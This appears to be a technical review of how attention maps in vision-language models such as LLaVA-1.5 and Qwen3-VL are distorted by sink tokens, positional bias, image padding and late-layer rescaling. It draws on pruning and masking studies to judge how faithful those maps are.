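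Zhang, Martin and colleagues tested a related correction on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B that moved attention only from visual sinks to other visual tokens and left the text sinks unchanged. Attention to the object in question rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B, and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy stayed flat in both models, even in a version that changed every head. They identified sinks differently from Kang and colleagues, so this is not a direct replication, but the result makes it less likely that visual sinks alone were limiting these models' accuracy.

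### Sinks inherited from the image encoder

Luo and colleagues take a more favourable view of sinks, at least of those that begin as high-norm tokens in the image encoder. They followed these tokens into the language model and measured the average attention each received while the model wrote its answer, across 1,000 image-question pairs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a sink inherited from the encoder received 1.13 per cent of the attention, a sink formed in the language model 1.27 per cent and an ordinary token 0.15 per cent. Each image had only three to five inherited sinks, which together received about 3 to 6 per cent.

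The pattern varied between models:

| Model | Inherited sink | Sink formed in the language model | Ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-0.5B | 0.72% | 1.81% | 0.13% |
| TinyLLaVA-3B | 3.29% | 3.67% | 0.11% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 1.17% | 0.54% | 0.34% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.13% | 1.27% | 0.15% |

Luo and colleagues take these weights as a sign of importance, but the weights alone are weak evidence, because the sinks in Kang and colleagues' study also had large weights and contributed little. The contents of the inherited sinks provide better evidence. Probes could identify the main object from them much more accurately than from other tokens. When Luo and colleagues passed isolated visual tokens through LLaVA-1.5-7B and converted each into words, the inherited sinks from 300 pictures of cats were strongly associated with "cat". Other tokens produced far fewer related words.

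Luo and colleagues also tested whether the language model can use this information. GPT-4o rated 600 questions on how complex the image was and how much the question concerned the whole scene. The language model then received either the inherited sinks alone or all the other visual tokens. The sinks alone worked well for the group with simple images, which they call global tasks. For questions about details in complex images, removing the sinks improved the answers.

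One training-free correction is therefore to move the inherited sinks to the front of the visual tokens, so that every later visual token can attend to them. This raised Molmo-7B-D's score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, from 49.4 to 51.2, and three other models gained 0.4 to 0.5 points. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, three of the four models did slightly worse. These results fit the idea that the sinks help with the whole image more than with detail, but most of the changes are too small to be strong evidence.

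### Whether the findings conflict

The sinks of Kang and colleagues and the inherited sinks of Luo and colleagues appear to be mostly different tokens. Kang and colleagues score tokens using dimensions 1415 and 2533, but Luo and colleagues found that inherited sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B have their extreme values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263. A token with extreme values only in those three dimensions would fall below the threshold, so the masking experiment would have left it in place. The small effect of masking is therefore not evidence against the usefulness of inherited sinks.

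Luo and colleagues suspect that the earlier study mixed up the effects of the two kinds of sink token. Their finding about the dimensions makes this less likely, unless many tokens have extreme values in both sets of dimensions. Counting those tokens would show whether it did.

VAR treats an inherited sink as an ordinary visual token and raises its weight by the same factor as the weight of a patch on the object, so this kind of bright spot would become brighter. The sink would also raise *r*, so a head could qualify as image-centric because it attends to an inherited sink in the background.

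*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* conflicts more directly with Luo and colleagues, as it concludes that encoder sinks carry little information about the particular image. It reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B makes little use of them, and that the average score was 52.8 with them removed, against 52.7 for the full model. It also averaged the encoder sinks within each of 1,000 images and found cosine similarities above 0.99 between these averages.

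However, very similar vectors can still carry useful information. Suppose two vectors share a component of length 10, and each also has a component of length 1 that is unrelated to the other's. Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, yet a probe can still read the small components. This would explain how Luo and colleagues' probes can be accurate even though the vectors are so similar.

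The removal experiment tests whether the inherited sinks are necessary, while the test with sinks alone tests whether they are sufficient. They may be sufficient to answer a simple question about the scene without being necessary, because other tokens also show the object. Gains on detailed questions could also offset losses on global ones in an average score.

The disagreement about attention is harder to explain. The two studies select encoder sinks differently. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* selects tokens with a norm above 75 in CLIP's last layer, while Luo and colleagues use a norm above 100 and work with the second-to-last layer, from which LLaVA-1.5 takes its visual tokens. Their layer is closer to what the language model receives, but only a comparison on the same tokens could show whether the selection method explains the disagreement.

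*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* argues that sinks which look alike can perform different computations. Some let a head suppress its output and others share information about the whole input, but both kinds appear on a heat map as bright spots in the background.

### What makes a visual token a sink

Kang and colleagues left open how particular visual tokens become sinks. Zhang, Martin and colleagues compared the keys of visual tokens with the key of the text sink, the text token that draws the most attention, and found a feature that visual sinks share. They studied ten models newer than LLaVA-1.5. They counted a visual token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times an even share of the attention within the image. Seven of the ten models had strong sinks by this definition.

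Their measure is a cosine similarity with the average visual key subtracted first:

$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{(k_j-\bar{k})\cdot(k_t-\bar{k})}{\|k_j-\bar{k}\|\,\|k_t-\bar{k}\|}$$

where *k<sub>j</sub>* is the key of visual token *j*, *k<sub>t</sub>* is the key of the text sink and *k̄* is the average key of the visual tokens. In all seven models, a randomly chosen sink had a higher value than a randomly chosen other visual token at least 99 per cent of the time. The length of the hidden state, a common sign of massive activations, met the same standard for the Qwen3-based models and Pixtral but failed it for all three Gemma-4 models. Massive activations are therefore one way for a visual token to become a sink, and there are others.

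Editing the keys showed that the text sink's direction causes visual sinks to attract attention. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, removing this direction from the visual sinks' keys reduced the sinks' share of attention within the image from 68 per cent to zero, while removing a random direction reduced it only to 66 per cent. Replacing the keys of eight random visual tokens with the text sink's key raised those tokens' share from zero to 97 per cent. The tests used only 20 images, but effects this large leave little doubt about the cause.

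When the edit covered every layer, the attention went back to the text sink. In the four models from the table of contributions, accuracy on a test of small visual details changed by at most three points. The brightest visual token was never on the object before the edit, but was on it in 16 to 72 per cent of images afterwards. These results do not establish whether such a map is also more faithful.

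In one comparison, the language model mattered more than the image encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder but have different language models, and sinks took 2 per cent of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24 per cent in InternVL3.5-8B. This is only weak evidence against the idea that LLaVA-1.5 inherits its sinks from its encoder, because Luo and colleagues found only faint encoder outliers in an earlier InternVL model.

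In Gemma-4, a few visual tokens become sinks when the text sink is out of reach. Most of the model's layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, and a large image pushes the start of the text out of that window. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues shrank the image until the whole input fitted, the image's share of the question's attention in these layers fell from 51–60 per cent to 14–19 per cent. Unlike the sinks in the other models, those in Gemma-4 have values of ordinary size and supply most of the layer's attention output. A correction that assumes every sink is empty would therefore remove information that Gemma-4 uses.

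Sinks may not explain every artefact in a last-layer map. In the Qwen3-based models with strong sinks, the sinks appeared near the middle layers and lasted until the second-to-last layer. Sinks collapsed in the last layer of nine of the ten models, including these. Yet *SAGE* (2026) shows a multimodal model whose last-layer maps highlight nearly the same regions for three different prompts.

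## Bias from token position and image padding

A region of the image can also stay bright because of its place in the token sequence. A language model processes a single sequence, so LLaVA-1.5 arranges the grid of patches in a row, taking them line by line from the top left to the bottom right. *MCA-LLaVA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this raster-scan order. With 24 patches per line, horizontal neighbours stay next to each other, but vertical neighbours are 24 places apart. The question follows the image, so the bottom right patch is closest to it and the top left patch is 575 places further away.

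### How rotary positions favour the bottom

The dot product of a query and a key is the same wherever the two tokens stand in the sequence. Many language models, including the one in LLaVA-1.5, therefore add information about order with rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match between text token *i* and visual token *j*, before the softmax, becomes

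$$s_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{r=1}^{d_k/2} \|q_i^{(r)}\|\,\|k_j^{(r)}\|\cos\left(\varphi_r + (i-j)\,\theta_r\right), \qquad \theta_r = 10000^{-2(r-1)/d_k}$$

Here *φ<sub>r</sub>* is the angle between the two arrows of pair *r* before the rotation, and *θ<sub>r</sub>* is the angle by which that pair turns per position. The formula depends on position only through the distance *i* − *j*. The first pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per position, and the last by about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

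If the arrows start out aligned, every cosine is largest at distance zero. As the distance grows, the cosines go out of phase with each other and the match tends to weaken. Suppose a pair with *θ* = 0.001 contributes 2 to the match when aligned, and the last word of the question comes 20 places after the bottom right patch and 595 places after the top left one. The pair then contributes 2 × cos(0.02) ≈ 2.00 for the bottom patch and 2 × cos(0.595) ≈ 1.66 for the top one. After the softmax, the bottom patch has 1.4 times the weight of the top one, even if both show the same thing. The match doesn't always weaken with distance, because arrows that start out at an angle can match best at some distance other than zero.

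*Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) shows that position numbers affect how much attention visual tokens receive from the text in LLaVA-1.5-7B. After all but 64 visual tokens were removed, the remaining ones received more attention if they were renumbered consecutively than if they kept their original position numbers, which had gaps.

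Some newer models use a version of RoPE called M-RoPE, which gives each token separate positions for time, height and width. *Where and How to Prune* (2026) derives that the match between two patches of the same image then depends on the differences between their height and width positions, not on their distance in the token sequence.

### The opposite pull of the causal mask

The causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones, favours the start of the sequence. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this by following information through several layers. If three tokens each spread their attention evenly over everything they can attend to, the first attends only to itself, the second to two tokens and the third to all three. After one layer, a third of the third token's content comes from the first token. In the next layer,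 the second token already contains some of the first, so the first token's share of the third rises to 61 per cent. After three layers it is 79 per cent.

Wu and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100 per cent as the number of layers grows, provided the learned matrices stay within certain bounds. With RoPE, each layer favours nearby tokens, but adding layers shifts the accumulated influence towards earlier ones. When they trained small networks to retrieve a label from a list of eight items, deeper networks favoured the start of the list more, and RoPE weakened this preference. Both the proof and the networks leave out much of a real model. For instance, the proof omits residual connections, which would help each token keep its own content.

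The result concerns influence accumulated over many layers, which attention rollout is meant to show, rather than attention in a single layer, so the two biases can coexist. A patch at the top of the image may receive little attention in one layer and still affect the answer through later patches that have absorbed its content. In LLaVA-1.5, the sequence starts with the system prompt, so much of the bias towards early tokens should fall on the prompt rather than the image.

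### How strong the bias is

Most measurements come from work on token pruning, which speeds up a model by discarding visual tokens that seem unimportant. FastV, a common baseline, keeps the visual tokens that receive the most attention from the last text token in an early layer. Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Feather the Throttle*, applied FastV after layer 3 of a model built from SigLIP and LLaMA 2 7B, and discarded 75 per cent of the visual tokens. On average, the remaining tokens lay 80.7 per cent of the way down the image, compared with about 50 per cent for an even selection. This bias towards the bottom was smaller when they pruned after layers 8, 16 or 24.

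Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, measured the slope in LLaVA-1.5 by fitting the curve

$$f(x) = \mu e^{\sigma x}$$

to the attention weights, where *x* runs from 0 at the start of the image's tokens to 1 at the end. For FastV on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, *σ* was 0.91, so the last patch received about 2.5 times as much attention as the first. They fitted the same curve to how often each patch survived pruning, and *σ* rose to 2.56, a 13-fold difference. Keeping only the highest weights thus turns a moderate slope into a strong preference for the bottom. A heat map that colours only the brightest cells would exaggerate the bias in the same way.

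The bias takes a different form in other models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) averaged attention maps from more than 1,000 photographs in *D2Pruner*. LLaVA's average map was brightest at the bottom, whereas InternVL's and Qwen-VL's were brightest at the edges. They attribute LLaVA's pattern to absolute position embeddings and the edge pattern to relative ones such as RoPE. This can't be the full explanation, because LLaVA-1.5's language model also uses RoPE.

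In *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold*, Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found fixed preferences for certain image positions in LLaVA-NeXT as well, strongest in the first two layers. They hypothesise that small asymmetries, such as those from RoPE, grow into these preferences.

### Padding

LLaVA-1.5 expects a square image, so photographs of other shapes are padded. If a photograph is twice as wide as it is high, padding fills 12 of the 24 rows in the token grid, or half of the 576 visual tokens. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues found that padding tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B often have the massive activations of sink tokens and receive a lot of attention. FastV, which prunes the visual tokens that receive the least attention, therefore kept many padding tokens and discarded parts of the picture.

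When the border was filled with the average colour, a constant or random values, the sinks stayed there. Filling it with a mirror image of the photograph moved them to background areas. FastV's average score on three benchmarks stayed between 62.0 and 62.3 with all four fills. Setting the border's attention to zero before ranking the tokens raised the score to 64.2. Cropping the border from a heat map is just as easy, but sinks inside the picture would remain.

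Correcting for position alone raised the same average from 62.0 to 64.0, and both corrections together raised it to 64.6. The combined gain of 2.6 points is well below the 4.2-point sum of the separate gains, so the two problems overlap. One likely reason is that wide photographs have a border at the bottom, where the positional bias is also strongest.

### Dividing out the average map

If a model favours the same places in every image, an average over many images should reveal this habit. For the correction in *D2Pruner*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran 1,000 photographs through the model with the prompt "Please describe the provided image." They averaged the attention from the last text token to each patch and used the result as the reference map. The corrected value of patch *j* is

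$$A_{\text{rel}}(j) = \frac{A(j)}{\bar{A}(j) + \varepsilon}$$

where *A* is the map for the current image and question, *Ā* is the average map and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The model needs to produce the average only once. If an image has a different number of patches, the method resizes the average map to fit.

Here is an invented example with a dog on a lawn:

| Patch | Weight in this image | Average weight | Ratio |
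|---|---|---|---|
| Sky, at the top | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 1.00 |
| Dog, in the middle | 0.0024 | 0.0016 | 1.50 |
| Grass, at the bottom | 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 1.04 |

The grass has the highest weight, but it gets almost as much in any image. After the division, the dog comes first.

Division can also create new bright spots. If a corner patch has an average weight of 0.0002 and happens to receive 0.0006, its ratio is 3, twice that of the dog. The average map may also reflect content as well as position, because people tend to put the subject of a photograph near the middle. Dividing by the map then penalises subjects in their usual place. *RoRA* (2026) uses two averages, one for a prompt that asks for a description and one for a prompt that asks for all visible objects. It uses the second to steer attention back towards places where objects are likely.

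Zhao, Yuan and colleagues compared the plain average map with their fitted curve by testing FastV on ten benchmarks, keeping 128 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 visual tokens. Dividing by the average map raised the mean score only from 59.6 to 59.8 and lowered eight of the ten scores. Dividing by the fitted curve raised the mean to 61.7. They attribute the difference to noise in the average map. The curve is smoother, but it can only rise or fall from one end of the sequence to the other, so it couldn't describe the preference for edges in InternVL and Qwen-VL.

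Another option is to rank the tokens without RoPE. Endo and colleagues report that this resolved the positional bias and greatly improved performance. When Zhao, Yuan and colleagues tried it with FastV, the mean score fell from 59.6 to 58.4. The two findings are compatible, because Endo and colleagues used a different model and also tested localization, in which the model has to find an object that a phrase describes. *ASAP* (Pathak and Han, 2026) instead changes the causal mask so that earlier patches can attend to later ones when ranking the tokens. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on TextVQA from 53.05 to 56.28 with about 128 tokens left.

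### What pruning reveals about a map

Pruning also serves as a large-scale test of attention maps. It keeps the patches a map ranks highest and removes the rest. If the map is faithful, the model should usually still answer correctly, since it still has the patches it depended on. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked patches instead.

The next table gives mean scores from Zhao, Yuan and colleagues on ten benchmarks, with visual tokens pruned from 576 to 128 (a 78 per cent reduction). Each cell shows the score before and after they corrected the ranking for position and padding. Without pruning, the 7B model scores 63.1 and the 13B model 66.0.

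| Pruning method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| FastV | 59.6 → 62.5 | 64.3 → 65.2 |
| PyramidDrop | 60.5 → 61.6 | 64.1 → 64.8 |
| SparseVLM | 62.0 → 62.4 | 65.2 → 65.3 |
| HiMAP | 59.0 → 61.4 | 63.2 → 64.2 |
| TokenCarve | 61.5 → 61.9 | 65.4 → 65.8 |
| iLLaVA | 59.7 → 61.7 | 63.9 → 64.9 |

All twelve scores rose, and in the 7B model the correction recovered 2.9 of the 3.5 points that FastV had lost. This is good evidence that some patches at the bottom and in the border received high attention without being needed.

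High scores are weaker evidence that the corrected map is faithful, because a method that never uses the question can score nearly as well. One such method, VisionZip, selects tokens by attention inside the image encoder and reached 61.7 in the same comparison with the 7B model.

Scores on many benchmarks also hold up when the selection is poor. When Endo and colleagues removed 75 per cent of the tokens with FastV, which left mostly the bottom of the image, scores fell by only 4.8 per cent on POPE and 7.7 per cent on GQA. They fell by 42.0 per cent on TextVQA and 88.9 per cent on RefCOCO, a test of localization. The bottom of the image was enough to answer most of the questions. Scores dropped little or not at all when Endo and colleagues removed the same tokens before they entered the language model, so the results did not depend on information that the remaining patches might have taken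 in from the top of the image during the first three layers.

Localization is therefore a stricter test. With 40 per cent of the tokens left, LLaVA-1.5-7B retained 70.8 per cent of its original localization score under FastV and 85.9 per cent under *D2Pruner*. With 10 per cent left, InternVL-2.5-8B retained 34.5 per cent under FastV and 85.7 per cent under *D2Pruner*. *D2Pruner* also avoids selecting patches that are similar to each other, so the correction accounts for only part of the improvement, but *D2Pruner* reports that the correction alone also beat FastV.

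Comparing scores across papers is risky. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with 128 tokens, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues report a POPE score of 72.0 for FastV, while *D2Pruner* reports 59.6. This 12.4-point gap is larger than the 11.1 points that the correction added to the 72.0 score.

Most of these tests also rank the patches in an early layer. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues repeated their test at several depths on TextVQA, again with 128 tokens left in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The correction raised FastV's score from 55.6 to 56.9 at layer 1, from 57.5 to 58.1 at layer 8, and from 58.0 to 58.1 at layer 16. The unpruned model scores 58.2, so the correction had little left to recover at layer 16. Pruning may do less harm there because the ranking is better, as Endo and colleagues observed in their model, or because the text tokens have already absorbed the relevant information from the image.

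## What late layers do with the image

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered questions about text in photographs almost as well with only 128 of its 576 visual tokens kept after layer 16 as it did with all of them. If the text tokens already hold the relevant image information by that depth, attention maps from later layers show weights that hardly affect the answer. Researchers have tested this by removing the image at a chosen layer and measuring how much worse the model performs.

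### Erasing the visual tokens

Song and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions about images. They replaced the hidden states of all visual tokens with zeros, one layer at a time, and recorded the accuracy. At a few early and middle layers, accuracy almost collapsed. They call these fusion layers, because the model seems to combine image and text there. Nearly all were within the first 20 layers, at similar depths in all seven models. Zeroing the visual tokens after layer 18 to 20 made little difference.

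But accuracy dropped again at a late layer, such as layer 29, in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP and VIP-LLaVA. Song and colleagues call this a "review" layer and compare it to a person glancing back at a picture before answering. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL had no review layer.

The meaning of the drop at layer 29 depends on whether the zeros carry over to later layers, which the experiment's description does not specify. If they do, erasing the image tokens at layer 25 also removes them from layer 29, and should hurt performance at least as much as erasing them at layer 29. A drop at layer 29 alone would then suggest a side effect of the method. If the zeros affect only one layer, the drop is stronger evidence that the model uses the image at layer 29, but the flat stretch after layer 20 shows only that the model can do without the image in any single layer there.

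A side effect is plausible because a token of zeros still attracts attention. In LLaVA-1.5, its key is zero, so it matches every query with a score of 0, and *e*<sup>0</sup> is 1. Suppose a head puts nearly all its weight on one word of the question, which scores 6. After the erasure, that word's weight is

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+576} \approx 0.41$$

The other 59 per cent of the head's attention goes to the 576 empty tokens, which add nothing to its output. The head now adds less than half as much text information as before, so accuracy could fall even if the head never used the image.

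### Blocking the path from image to text

Masking the attention scores, as in the experiments on sinks, avoids this problem. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) did this in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* with four LLaVA models and six types of GQA question, using only questions the models had answered correctly. They blocked one connection at a time in a window of nine layers, moved the window through the model, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed.

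The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

| Blocked connection | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| From the image to the question, layers 0–4 | About −60% on average |
| From the image to the question, around layer 10 | About −21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| From the question to the last token, middle layers | Up to about −30% for one question type |
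| From the image to the last token, any layer | Almost none, apart from a slight drop for one question type |

In the early layers, most of the loss came from blocking patches outside the relevant objects, but around layer 10 it came mainly from blocking the patches that show those objects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question's tokens first receive general information about the image and then the relevant details. The last token, where the model produces its answer, gets this information from the question's tokens.

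Many attention maps show the weights from that last token to the image. In this experiment, removing those weights barely changed the probability of the model's answer. Such a map can still show which patches match the question, but not the main route by which information from the image reached the answer.

The depths are approximate because the window spans nine layers, so blocking "around layer 10" covers layers 6 to 14. The results also don't cover wrong answers because of how the questions were chosen.

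*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found the same route in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a newer model that also takes in sound and video. Blocking these inputs from the question's tokens in the middle layers caused large losses, while blocking them from the last token changed almost nothing. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for LLaVA-1.5-7B by estimating how much information about the answer comes from vision and how much from language. Information available only from vision declined with depth, and information available only from language dominated the last layer.

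Even if late layers take little from the image, at least part of their computation concerns how to write the answer. Zhang and colleagues converted the last token's hidden state into words at every layer. Around the middle of LLaVA-1.5-13B, the probability of the correct answer in lowercase rose from near zero to between 20 and 70 per cent. In later layers, the capitalised form of the same word replaced the lowercase one.

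Song and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL answer from its intermediate layers and found almost no correct answers before layer 18. They take this as a sign that the model has not combined image and text before that layer. But the step that converts hidden states into words is trained on the last layer, so an earlier layer may hold the answer in a form that this step can't convert.

### Longer answers and newer models

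Long answers depend on the image differently from one-word answers. In *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024), InternVL2-76B described 80 photographs, and a language model compared the objects in each description with those in the original description. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when objects go missing or new ones appear. Even with the image available almost throughout, it was only about 0.8, mainly because the language model sometimes matched objects inconsistently.

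Blocking access to the image from layer 40 of 80 onwards hardly changed the score. The score was 0.4 when only the words of the description were denied access, in every layer. The model could still name prominent objects using information already in the prompt's tokens, but it needed direct access to the image for other details. Kaduri and colleagues found that it retrieved these details mostly in the middle layers.

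Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested newer models on problems that require long reasoning. They removed all visual tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers for the entire answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent on WeMath (mathematics problems with figures), LogicVista (logic), MMStar (general perception and reasoning) and HallusionBench (misleading images and questions).

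| Model | Benchmark | Image in all layers | Without last 5 | Without last 10 | Without last 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | WeMath | 72.3 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | LogicVista | 50.9 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMStar | 68.0 | 67.5 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HallusionBench | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 68.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | WeMath | 72.0 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 59.6 |
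| InternVL3.5-8B | LogicVista | 46.2 | 46.4 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | MMStar | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.9 | 62.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | HallusionBench | 70.6 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 67.1 |

Both models did nearly as well without the image in the last five layers. This supports the view that attention maps from the end of the network show little that affects the answer.

How late the image matters depends on the task as well as the model, so the results do not support layer 20 as a general boundary. Removing the image from the last 15 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers, starting at layer 21, lowered its score by 20 points on WeMath and 25 on LogicVista. Part of the difference from LLaVA-1.5-7B could be due to relative depth, since layer 20 is 63 per cent of the way through that model's 32 layers, while layer 21 is only 58 per cent of the way through Qwen3-VL-8B. But Qwen3-VL-8B still lost 11 points on LogicVista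 when the removal started at layer 26, 72 per cent of the way through.

### How rescaling magnifies weak attention

A late map can look just as vivid as a map from a middle layer, even if the image receives far less attention. This is because most maps show each patch's share of the attention within the image:

$$m_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_{k \in \text{image}} \alpha_k}$$

If the image gets 2 per cent of a late layer's attention and one patch gets 0.4 per cent, that patch makes up 20 per cent of the map, 115 times an equal share among the 576 patches. In a middle layer where the image gets 20 per cent, a patch with the same weight makes up only 2 per cent of the map.

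| | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the whole image | 20% | 2% |
| Attention to the patch | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| The patch's share of the map | 2% | 20% |

The patch becomes ten times brighter even though the text token gives it the same attention weight in both layers. Scaling the colours so that the highest weight in each map is brightest has a similar effect.

How much rescaling distorts a late layer's attention map depends on the model. In InternVL2-76B, Kaduri and colleagues found that attention to the image was high in layers 0 to 5, dropped sharply, and recovered somewhat in layers 20 to 40. After the first few layers, most of the attention went to the prompt's tokens, which made up less than 5 per cent of the sequence. By contrast, *Spotlight and Shadow* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that attention to the image in LLaVA-1.5 peaked at layer 25 of 32.

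### Conflicting accounts of late maps

Researchers disagree about what attention maps from late layers highlight. Song and colleagues examined LLaVA-1.5 on 1,000 TextVQA questions. For each image, they marked the region needed for the answer and the irrelevant regions with high attention, then averaged the rescaled attention in each kind of region at every layer. Attention to the needed region gradually rose with depth, while attention to the irrelevant regions stayed high at every layer, so on this account late layers highlight the right place but keep the artefacts.

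The distractors were selected because they received high attention, so high attention in some layers was guaranteed. The useful finding is that their attention stayed high across layers, which agrees with the evidence on sink tokens.

In *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a decline instead. They measured attention from the last prompt token in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 100 photographs from COCO. In each layer, they called a head "sensitive" if its attention to the image was more than one standard deviation above the layer's average and "insensitive" if it was more than one below. In the middle layers, the sensitive heads highlighted relevant regions. Towards the last layers, the attention map averaged over all heads became less like the map of these heads and more like that of the insensitive heads in layer 1.

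Yang and colleagues conclude that late layers overwrite visual evidence with early noise and that this causes hallucinations. They base a correction on this idea. The correlations are evidence that the maps change, but not that the change affects the answers, because the averages cover all 100 images without separating right answers from wrong ones.

Their measure of how spread out the attention is, called entropy, is also hard to interpret:

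$$H = -\sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$$

The formula uses the original weights, so the result depends on how much attention the image gets in total. If the weights are even over 576 patches, *H* is about 1.59 when the image gets 20 per cent of the attention and 0.21 when it gets 2 per cent. A low value can therefore mean that the image gets little attention, even if that attention is spread evenly.

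In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the most favourable account of the late layers. They used VisualCOT, a set of questions about images in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence, and compared the average attention per visual token inside and outside the boxes. In models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, deeper layers gave much more attention to tokens inside the boxes, even when the answer was wrong.

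They infer that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it. But the attention may instead reach the right patch when the patch's vector lacks the detail needed to answer, as *MLLMs Know Where to Look* suggested for small text. The attention may also come too late to affect the answer. Comparing attention inside and outside the boxes can't separate these explanations.

Liu and colleagues also saw isolated bright patches far from the evidence. They suspect that these patches share textures or edges with the evidence. The masking experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B suggest that at least some of the patches are sinks.

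### Where the disagreement comes from

The papers conflict partly because "deep" refers to different layers in each. In their examples, Liu and colleagues highlight layers 16 to 26. Yang and colleagues describe good maps in a middle stage, followed by a decline in the final layers. In the aircraft example from Song and colleagues, attention to the logo peaked near layer 20. A 32-layer model could therefore locate the evidence well around layer 20 and lose focus near the end, which would fit much of all three accounts.

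*Spotlight and Shadow* adds evidence for a late decline. It measured how well LLaVA-1.5 recognised objects when it had to answer from each layer. Accuracy peaked at layer 25, where attention to the image also peaked, and fell by 4.45 per cent in deeper layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy peaked at layer 17 and then fell by 11.12 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute this decline to knowledge of language overriding the image. In the test by Song and colleagues, however, Qwen2.5-VL's answers kept improving as the output layer moved deeper. The two tests used different models and questions, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

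The measures also respond differently to a few bright patches. Yang and colleagues compare maps with Pearson correlation. Song and colleagues use the Hellinger distance between two rescaled maps *p* and *q*, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no patch in common:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{q_j}\right)^2}$$

They found that maps from shallow layers were far from the last layer's map, which seems to contradict the finding that late maps return to the pattern of layer 1. The distance generally shrank with depth, but in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT it rose again at layer 29.

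Both results could come from the same maps. Suppose two maps each put 20 per cent of their weight on the same patch, but one spreads the rest evenly over the upper half of the image and the other over the lower half. The maps are almost the same by Pearson correlation (about 0.95) but almost completely different by Hellinger distance (0.89). The correlation depends mostly on the shared patch, while the Hellinger distance also reflects the other 80 per cent of the weight.

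In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shared bright patches may come from fixed preferences for certain positions, which can affect layer 1 directly, or from high-norm tokens from the image encoder, which are present before the first layer. The patches are unlikely to be sinks with massive activations, because these activations first appear in layer 2.

Liu and colleagues use another measure, AUROC, to find the layers that best locate the evidence. AUROC is the probability that a random patch inside the evidence box has a higher weight than a random patch outside it. Five sinks among 500 outside patches can lower this probability by at most one percentage point, however bright they are. A map can therefore have a very high AUROC even when its brightest patches are outside the evidence box.

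An attention map also depends on which text token it is drawn from. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) asked four LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL models to name the fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated written puzzle. Attention to the image peaked when the models wrote the fruit's name and fell when they wrote the number that answered the puzzle. A map drawn from the token that produces the number would show weak attention to the image, even though the model had just used the image to name the fruit.

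In long reasoning, access to the image matters less as the answer grows. When Sammani and Deligiannis removed the visual tokens from all layers after Qwen3-VL-8B had written 50 tokens, its score on WeMath fell from 72.3 to 64.6. Removing them after 200 tokens lowered it only to 71.7. A late word in a long answer may therefore depend on what the model has already written about the image, and an attention map over the image can't show that dependence.

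TextVQA questions often have one small target, whereas a general photograph from COCO may have several relevant regions or none that stands out. A drift towards fixed patterns would be easier to see when the prompt doesn't favour one part of the image. Song and colleagues marked targets only in TextVQA images, and Yang and colleagues measured the drift only on COCO photographs, so comparing their results can't show how much the prompt affects the visibility of the drift.

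### A few heads that locate objects

Averaging a layer's attention maps across heads can hide the good ones. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) searched the heads in all but the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B for ones that reliably highlight the object a phrase describes. The average map looked sparse and noisy, but a few heads located the objects well. The best two were heads 24 and 13 of layer 14.

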